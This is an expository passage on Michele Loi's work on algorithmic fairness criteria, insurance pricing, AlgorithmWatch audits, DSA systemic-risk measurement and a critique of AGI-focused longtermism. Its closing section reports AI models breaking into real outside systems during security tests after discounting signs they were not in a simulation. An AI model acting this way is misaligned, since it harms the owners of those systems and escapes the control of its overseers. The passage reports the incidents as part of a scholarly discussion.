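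Brian Hedden's thought experiment is a harder test. Each person carries a coin with a known bias and goes to one of two rooms at random. A program reads the bias and predicts how the coin will land. It treats nobody unfairly, yet its error rates can differ between the rooms, because one room may happen to hold more coins that are close to even. So equal error rates are not always necessary for fairness. Loi and Heitz agree, and claim only that equal error rates are sufficient in the judge's case.

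Calibration within groups was the only criterion Hedden examined that he did not rule out. It requires a score to match the true frequency in each group, which is slightly stronger than between-group calibration. But Baumann and Loi note in *Fairness and Risk* (2023) that he reached it by eliminating the others and supported it mainly with the intuition that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone.

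Hedden could still object that the judge's labels may come from a calibrated score with separate thresholds for men and women. The predictions would then be fair by his standard, and only the decision would depart from calibration. Fabian Beigang makes this distinction in *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness*, where predictions aim at accuracy and decisions allocate goods. Loi and Heitz answer that the label, rather than the score behind it, harms or helps prisoners. They also mention a version with a single threshold and a score that programmers have deliberately miscalibrated to equalise the errors. This version is the better counterexample to Hedden because the predictions themselves violate calibration.

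### Fair equality of chances

Two cases show that the right criterion varies, but not how to find it. Loi, the philosopher Anders Herlitz and Heidari drafted a general answer in 2019 and published the finished article, *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, in 2023. They start from Rawls's idea of an imperfect procedure, which aims at a just result that can be defined in advance but does not always reach it. A criminal trial, for example, should convict all the guilty and nobody else, but sometimes it fails. They ask when such unjust outcomes are also unfair to a group.

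Their principle has three variables. *J*, the justifier, is whatever justifies an inequality in the case at hand, such as need, responsibility or merit. *U* is the benefit or harm that people receive, and *G* is their socially salient group. Fair equality of chances requires that people with the same *J* have the same expected *U*, whatever their group:

E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *G* = *g*) = E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *G* = *g*′), for all groups *g* and *g*′ and every *j*

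Luck may still favour some people over others. If innocent defendants born on even dates are acquitted more often than those born on odd dates, the outcomes are unjust, but nobody's social position depends on that difference. The same gap between Black and white defendants would make the procedure unfair.

An example about exams, which they adapt from the philosopher Robert Long, shows that a calibrated procedure can hide large differences in how it treats two groups. A grader marks 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, and each grade, A or B, is right two-thirds of the time in both groups. But the grader gives an A to 300 Muslims and only three Buddhists. Only two of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who wrote them. If the quality of the paper is what justifies the grade, these students have the same *J* but very different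 chances of getting an A.

As in the 2018 framework, each criterion follows from a choice of what justifies an inequality (*J*) and what counts as the benefit (*U*). The principle becomes separation when *J* is the true outcome *Y* and *U* is the decision *D*, and between-group calibration when *J* is *D* and *U* is *Y*.

Loi and colleagues illustrate separation with an imagined city that gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. Leaving early justifies the payment, so children who would leave should have the same chance of getting it whatever their race. They admit the uncomfortable consequence that, if Black children leave school more often, the white children who receive cash will on average need it less than the Black children who do.

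Their example for calibration is much less natural. A company lets amateurs drive racing cars and advises the riskier drivers against it. To get calibration, Loi and colleagues must assume that only those whom the company advises to race have a full moral claim to survive, and that survival is the only benefit that counts. They call these assumptions ad hoc and accept that calibration might never be a valid criterion of fairness. Under the principle, a dispute about statistics becomes a dispute about what people are owed, which has to be settled by other theories. This is still progress, because two people who disagree about the exam can now say whether they differ over the justifier or the benefit.

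The principle also applies to unequal errors that group membership does not cause. Suppose the grader is worse at judging young students' papers, and one religious group is younger. Religion does not cause the errors, and changing a student's religion would not change their grade, but Loi and colleagues still call the result unfair if the link between age and religion is a stable fact about the society. Critics who think discrimination requires a cause could accept that the group has a complaint but not call it discrimination.

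Sune Holm argued that several statistical criteria apply the philosopher John Broome's principle that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle concerns each person's own chances, while the criteria equalise group averages. For example, everyone in one group might have a 50% chance of a loan, while in another group half the members are certain to get one and the other half are certain not to. The groups' average chances are equal, but the individuals' chances are not, which violates Broome's principle. Baumann and Heitz later extended fair equality of chances in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*.

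### Beyond equality between groups

All the criteria so far demand equality, which an institution can achieve by making everyone worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) therefore keep the benefit, the groups and the justifier, but add a choice of "pattern of justice". The pattern can be equality, *maximin* (make the worst-off group as well off as possible), *prioritarianism* (give the worst-off group's benefits extra weight) or *sufficientarianism* (bring every group up to some minimum).

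They illustrate the difference with a cancer drug. Over the next year, a patient who takes it without side effects loses no healthy life, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. The hospital treats patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Minority patients meet this threshold less often because the drug's trials did not represent them well.

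Statistical parity would require the hospital to treat more of them. But a patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects loses 0.56 on average with the drug (70% of 0.8) and only 0.4 without it. To equalize treatment rates, the hospital might also refuse majority patients whom the drug would help, so both groups would lose. Maximin rules this out. The example works so neatly because the hospital's cost-saving threshold happens to be the point at which the drug starts to benefit patients. Maximin therefore requires no correction, and the unrepresentative trials that caused the inequality remain unchanged.

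Hertweck, Heitz and Loi revised this programme in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). Most theories of justice are about what individuals should get, whereas fairness criteria compare groups. The earlier work had applied these theories to groups by replacing each person's benefit with the group's average, and Hertweck and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose everyone needs a certain amount of food to survive. In one group, 95% have barely enough and 5% have almost nothing, so the average falls below the minimum. In another, 95% have slightly too little and 5% have a great deal, so the average is above it. A test based on averages therefore passes the second group, even though nearly everyone in it starves. Hertweck and colleagues criticise other papers on these grounds, including the 2018 framework for its brief remarks on maximin, but the criticism applies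 equally to the sufficientarian test in the 2023 framework.

On the revised view, an institution first chooses an ideal for individuals, such as everybody having enough food. No real system achieves the ideal fully, so the institution should measure how far the system falls short and whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. For the second measure, it could compare the share of each group that has enough food. The two measures can give different results. For example, a bank that grants loans by tossing a coin treats groups alike but ignores whether applicants can repay.

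They examine maximin by comparing two sets of hourly wages. In the first, group A earns €10, €30 and €50, and group B earns €20, €40 and €60. In the second, group B earns €10, €20 and €30, and group A earns €40, €50 and €60. The worst-off person earns €10 in both, so maximin ranks the sets equally. But in the second set, group B has the three lowest wages, so someone who cares about opportunity should prefer the first.

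Hertweck and colleagues do not settle the trade-off when the tests conflict, but they mention Rawls's solution, which gives fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. They also consider an earlier proposal by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell to replace equality between groups with a minimum for each group, which avoids levelling down.

### Insurance

Insurers routinely charge people according to predictions, which makes insurance a good test of these ideas. Loi, who has declared consulting fees from the insurer AXA, first studied the subject with Christen in *Choosing how to discriminate* (Loi and Christen 2021). They distinguish direct statistical discrimination, in which an insurer deliberately uses group membership to set prices, from indirect discrimination, in which using another feature has a similar effect. After a European court ruled in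 2011 against using gender to set premiums, British men still paid more for car insurance on average. Insurers could, for instance, charge more for modified cars. If men modify their cars more often, they pay more on average even though nobody asks their sex. Loi and Christen examine how far insurers should reduce such effects when doing so makes their predictions less accurate.

Baumann and Loi discuss the choice of criterion only for private insurance in which customers share the cost of bad luck and low-risk customers have no duty to subsidise high-risk ones. Insurers traditionally call a premium fair if it equals the customer's expected claims. But nobody can observe one person's risk. An insurer can only estimate it from people who are similar in some respect, and the estimate depends on which similarities the insurer chooses.

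Statistical parity would give each group the same average premium. If one group has higher risks, an insurer that also wants to treat equal risks equally will generally have to charge everybody the same. Low-risk customers would then leave unless the state made them buy insurance. Separation would give people with the same actual claims the same average premium. This defeats the purpose of insurance, because two equally risky drivers should pay the same even if only one later crashes.

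That leaves between-group calibration, which Baumann and Loi argue for directly. Suppose men and women each pay $800 a year, but the men's expected claims are twice the women's. The men get twice as much cover for their money, as if a baker sold them twice as much bread for the same price. In fair equality of chances, the premium is the justifier and the expected payout is the benefit. Insurance is a far more natural case for calibration than the racing company.

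Baumann and Loi tested the criterion on a dataset of 678,013 French car insurance policies. A model that did not include the age of the cars disadvantaged owners of cars less than ten years old compared with others who paid the same premium. When they added the car's age, the systematic difference disappeared and the predictions became slightly more accurate. Withholding a feature from a model can therefore make it less fair, although they warn that the result may not hold for other data. An EU insurer could not fix a gap between men and women in the same way, because the court has forbidden insurers to price by gender.

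Calibration does not test whether it is fair for premiums to differ. A luck egalitarian would object if a person with an inherited heart condition paid more because of bad luck, even if they got as much cover per euro as everyone else. Baumann and Loi accept that justice may require the healthy to subsidise the sick in health insurance, so their conclusion holds only where a society has already decided that people may bear the cost of their own risks.

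## AlgorithmWatch: public-sector audits, platform risks and the dispute over AGI (2020–2026)

Loi's Zurich work on transparency had left open how the public could put pressure on companies. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, tries to apply that pressure. It investigates how companies and authorities automate decisions, and campaigns for rules to govern this automation. For a 2020 report, it surveyed automated decision-making systems in 16 European countries. Angela Müller sits on its executive board and runs its Swiss branch, AlgorithmWatch CH. Loi has written for the organisation since at least March 2020, when it published his study of algorithms in personnel management.

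His titles at AlgorithmWatch have varied. His Lawve AI profile of August 2026 lists two years and five months as senior scientific advisor, so he started in about March 2024 if he still held the post then. AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch calls him "senior research advisor" on a page that also lists an article from September 2025. The University of Zurich calls him "senior scientific manager" without giving a date, and The Org, a business directory, lists a nearly identical title alongside his teaching in Milan. That teaching began in autumn 2024, so he may have used the advisor and manager titles at the same time.

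Loi taught "AI, Ethics and Law" in the master's programme on human-centred AI at the University of Milan in 2024/25. The university's 2026/27 listing, *Ai, Ethics and Law*, gives Andrea Rossetti and Attila Tanyi as the teachers, so he had probably handed the course over by then. He began working as an independent consultant in about March 2026.

### A checklist for public offices

In *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector*, Loi, Mätzener and colleagues (2021) want every authority to assess an automated system before and during its use. One reason is that people who distrust a tax office's software cannot switch to another office, whereas a bank's customers can change banks. Their tool for this assessment grew out of a study that AlgorithmWatch and the University of Basel did for the Canton of Zurich.

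The administration fills in the tool itself. Officials first answer a triage checklist about signs that the system could harm people, restrict their autonomy or treat them unfairly. For each warning sign they find, they must answer matching questions from another checklist, and these answers make up a transparency report. The report gets longer as the number of warning signs grows, and a system with none needs no report. Loi and colleagues do not ask officials for a risk score. They also do not sort systems into risky and harmless types in advance, because they think the risks depend on the case.

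Like design publicity, the report covers the system's goals, definitions and performance. It also names the people responsible and explains how to challenge a decision. Officials have to start writing it while the system is in development, because they cannot reconstruct some of the information later. If the report shows that the system is inadequate, they should rethink the goal or spend more on a solution. Loi and colleagues work through an invented example, a Swiss version of COMPAS.

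They also want a public register of all such systems that lists each system's purpose, its underlying model, who developed it and who uses it, along with any transparency report. An authority could withhold a report for a good reason, such as protecting personal data, but would then have to give it to a suitable oversight body and publicly name that body.

The triage is the weak point because the official who answers the questions works for the office that wants the system. If that official overlooks a warning sign, nobody writes the report. A register would at least let journalists and researchers see that the system exists. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that openness deters bad conduct only when the public is paying attention. They also note that citizens dealing with an authority often have no alternative, so information can't help them choose.

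On 16 December 2025, AlgorithmWatch announced a revised version of the tool, which is for companies as well as authorities. *Using AI responsibly*, which contains the tool, recommends sharing the report inside the organisation and "optimally" with the public. This is a weaker demand on companies than the 2021 proposal placed on authorities, although AlgorithmWatch still wants a register for the public sector. A joint project called HUMAN combines the checklists with a method for consulting employees and the people a system affects, so outsiders can point out problems that the official missed.

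### Putting a number on platform risk

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. These companies must identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning the risks they pose to rights, elections, health or other public goods. The law contains no procedure for identifying such risks. In *Making sense of the Digital Services Act*, Loi (2023) proposed one for risks to freedom of speech and media pluralism. AlgorithmWatch planned to use it to judge the companies' own assessments.

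The method separates an event, *A*, from the harmful consequence, *C*, that may follow. If *p* is the probability of the event, *p*′ the probability of the harm once the event has happened, and *v*(*C*) the disvalue of the harm, then

risk = *p* × *p*′ × *v*(*C*)

Loi's example is a man who may forget a backpack with a computer in it. Forgetting it is the event, and its theft is the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that he forgets it on one day in 100, that a thief takes it 30% of the time when he does, and that the computer is worth €1,000. His risk is 0.01 × 0.3 × €1,000, or €3 a day. If he also keeps €4,000 worth of work on the computer without a backup, the disvalue grows and the risk rises to €15 a day. Backing up the files lowers the risk again, even though he is still just as likely to forget the backpack.

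For freedom of speech, the event is that an algorithm flags a post as a likely breach of the platform's rules, and the harm is that the platform then deletes a post it should have left alone. Loi suggests using the law as the standard, so that a deletion counts as harmful if the post was neither criminal nor pornographic. If the platform's own rules were the standard, critics could accuse a company only of applying them badly. Facebook, for example, once removed the famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The picture did violate its guidelines, and the company restored it only after a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister had protested.

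Suppose people post a billion items in a year across all platforms. One platform's algorithm flags 20 million of them, and the platform deletes 5 million of those although they are neither criminal nor pornographic. Then *p* is 2%, *p*′ is 25%, and their product is 0.5%. The number of flagged posts cancels out, so the result is the share of everything posted online that this platform flagged and wrongly deleted. A small forum that deletes half its members' posts will score close to zero. This measure suits a law about risks to society, but a comparison of how carefully two companies moderate would need to divide by each company's own posts.

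The disvalue, *v*(*C*), is harder to determine. Much spam is neither criminal nor pornographic, so if every deletion counted the same, a good spam filter would look like a serious threat to democracy. Loi lets the disvalue vary. A utilitarian would give more weight to posts on an important platform, by influential people, or by dissenters whose views help a society find the truth. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rights, might treat every unjustified deletion as equally wrong. Two analysts with identical data could therefore report very different risks. Loi accepts this and says the real difficulty is deciding which observations matter and why.

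He also separates measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. A platform could bring its score to zero by deleting nothing, but hate speech would then drive some people out of the debate. A high score means that a company, rather than a democratic institution, is setting many of the limits on speech.

On media pluralism, Loi distinguishes a variety of outlets from a variety of content. For outlets, the event is a search that presents a news source prominently, neutrally or favourably, and with easy access to it. The harm is that the top results include only dominant outlets, for example the smallest set of outlets that together have more than half the audience. Lower results matter little because about 84% of clicks go to the first three. Suppose three outlets have 22%, 17% and 14% of the audience, or 53% in all. If 200 of 1,000 searches present a news source in this way, and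 150 of those have only these three outlets at the top, then *p* is 20%, *p*′ is 75%, and their product is 15%.

Variety of content is much harder to count, because someone must first decide which differences matter. Loi suggests looking at everything a user saw in the two months around a referendum or, without such data, checking whether each search gave arguments for both sides. Balance does not always mean equal space, and a search for the truth about climate change should not give disinformation the same prominence as the scientific consensus. He expects these value judgements to restrict the method to narrow case studies.

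The platforms alone hold most of the data, so outsiders would have to work with samples. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (July 2024), AlgorithmWatch's Oliver Marsh reported on a series of exercises with outside researchers. He found that many of their difficulties were practical, and that the researchers could suggest possible cases of systemic risk even while its definition stayed vague.

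### What "systemic" means in EU practice

Systemic risk was still undefined when Loi returned to the problem in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a 2025 paper with Andrea Ferrario, his former Zurich co-author, and Matteo Fabbri. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for general-purpose AI models, and the paper reviews complaints that the term covers technical risk, social risk and uncertainty without distinguishing them, which makes systemic risk hard to measure.

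The EU's General Court gave the first substantial answer on 19 November 2025, when it ruled on Amazon's challenge to the decision to treat its store as a very large platform. In banking, a risk is systemic if one institution's failure can spread to others, and Amazon argued that a marketplace belongs to no such system. The court held instead that a risk is systemic if it threatens society as a whole because it could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Palumbo's *What makes a risk "systemic"?* concludes that scale and impact are now the test, and that connections between companies matter only where they add to these. Loi's decision to divide by all content online fits this reading well, since it gives most weight to the platforms that regulate the most speech.

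The court did not say how to measure anything, and the companies do it in different ways. Loi had thought the companies were unlikely to publish their assessments, but they did, about a year before Scott (2025) looked back on the first round in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks Under the Digital Services Act*. Watolla (2026) compared the social media platforms in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* and found that very few define systemic risk. All but Google rate severity on a scale, which has three levels at Snapchat, four at Pinterest and five at TikTok, LinkedIn, Meta and X. Some rate probability by how likely a harm is, while TikTok also considers how often it happened in the past.

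The platforms' results are hard to compare. Facebook rates its risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 and its risk from copyright infringement at tier 2 before countermeasures, and both at tier 2 afterwards. Pinterest rates illegal content as a whole, as "medium" before countermeasures and "low" after. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, could have resolved this in its first annual report, but Watolla found that it mostly summarised submissions from companies and campaigners without assessing which risks are most common or which countermeasures work. As of April 2026, Europe had a court's account of how large a systemic risk must be but no common way to measure one, although two platforms using Loi's formula would at least have counted the same things.

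### The position paper against AGI and longtermism

In September 2025, Loi published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* with Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch. They argue that public debate pays too much attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, and to superintelligence, which would exceed human abilities in most domains. They blame this partly on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. They also blame effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence and calculation.

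They concede that long-term risks from AI are real, that future people matter morally, and that AI companies are right to test whether their models could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. But they make three objections to the reasoning that puts preventing extinction above everything else.

Loi and colleagues accuse people who treat AGI as destiny of technological determinism. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was confident that his company knew how to build it, and the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that business as usual would require current trends to "grind to a halt". Loi and colleagues argue that once everyone assumes AGI is coming, the question becomes how to align it with human values, and citizens no longer get to ask whether they want it. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it works less well against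 the pessimists. The paper treats Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut AI development down as a gloomier form of determinism, yet calling for a shutdown implies that development can be stopped. Forecasting that a trend will probably continue is also different from saying that no government could stop it.

The charge of false precision concerns expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future unless humanity goes extinct, and a research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The programme then saves a million lives on average, far more than a hospital that saves 10,000. If it lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves a thousand on average, fewer than the hospital. The ranking depends on which figure is right, and nobody can observe that. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are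 opinions, often collected by polling experts, whereas expected utility theory ideally uses frequencies, as with coin tosses. They cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's point that no class of similar past cases exists from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI.

But subjective probabilities are normal where no frequencies exist. The statistician Leonard Savage built a standard version of expected utility theory on them, and a government preparing for nuclear war has to rely on them. Loi and colleagues use them too. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, and that countries would then fail to cooperate, leaving humanity unable to deal with threats to its existence. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though nobody has observed a frequency for either. The charge does hold against people who report such numbers without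 saying how little supports them, or who act on a difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

The charge of an illusion of neutrality is that the method takes a political side, because it can easily count trillions of future lives but has no good way to count dignity or justice. A policy of preventing extinction seems neutral because nearly everyone agrees extinction would be bad. On a rights-based view, some acts are wrong however many people benefit. But people who hold this view and reject the sums still have a strong reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone, because that would violate the rights of everyone alive.

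Concern about AI catastrophe does not require longtermism either. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, without counting anyone unborn. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 800,000 lives on average, far more than the hospital. The one-in-a-million programme would save only 8,000 people now alive, fewer than the hospital. Counting future generations changes the result only when the probabilities are very small. The position paper is therefore a good answer to someone who relies on tiny chances of enormous losses, but not to someone who thinks the danger is a few per cent within a lifetime.

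Loi and colleagues propose focusing on rights, on who has power over whom, and on harms that people can document. Their examples include tools for assessing AI's effect on fundamental rights, and investigations of data centres and of the working conditions of people who train AI. AlgorithmWatch also tested chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that their safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. Some of these remedies would serve both camps. An outside auditor with access to a company's models can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and a duty to report accidents is useful whether they harm one applicant or a whole city. Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory. They think this stops being possible once one side treats extinction as a categorically greater concern.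 Some longtermists do treat it that way, but not everyone who works on AI safety does.

### Does the attack hit Loi's own formula?

The 2023 measure of platform risk is an expected value, calculated by multiplying probabilities by a disvalue, as longtermists do. It adds up individual violations of free speech into a total that is bad for society. A strict defender of rights would object to this kind of aggregation both here and in longtermism.

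Loi has a partial defence. His probabilities are frequencies that someone could count over millions of similar events, and he says that the score does not settle what to do. The longtermist calculation has no such counts and is meant to set priorities. But the disvalue of a deleted post in Loi's calculation is a convention, so the final product is no more objective than that convention. The consistent position is that expected values are useful when people can check the inputs and treat the result as one consideration among several. The 2025 paper comes close to this in expressing openness to quantitative methods, though its description of mathematics in moral argument as "mere pretense" goes much further.

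Two footnotes show how far Loi's position had shifted by 2025. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that people unsure which moral theory is right should weigh each theory's verdict by how credible they find it. In 2023, Loi cited this proposal as a way to express a deontologist's judgements in numbers. In 2025, he and his colleagues wrote that it fails under their criticism, but that they had no space for the full argument. Without that argument, a reader cannot tell whether the disvalue in the 2023 formula still has a deontological version.

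### The paper after the events of 2026

Fourteen months later, the charge of determinism had partly held up. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That makes it harder to dismiss very capable AI as a speculative assumption. But the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which fits Loi and colleagues' argument that people still decide how fast to go.

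Their contrast between concrete present harms and imagined future catastrophes has held up less well. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted signs that they were not. These cases don't establish the probability of extinction, but they are documented instances of AI acting outside its developers' control, with identifiable victims. Loi and colleagues had also written that a focus on long-term risk places no near-term burden on AI companies, but by December 2026 the European Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over such escapes, according to Reuters.
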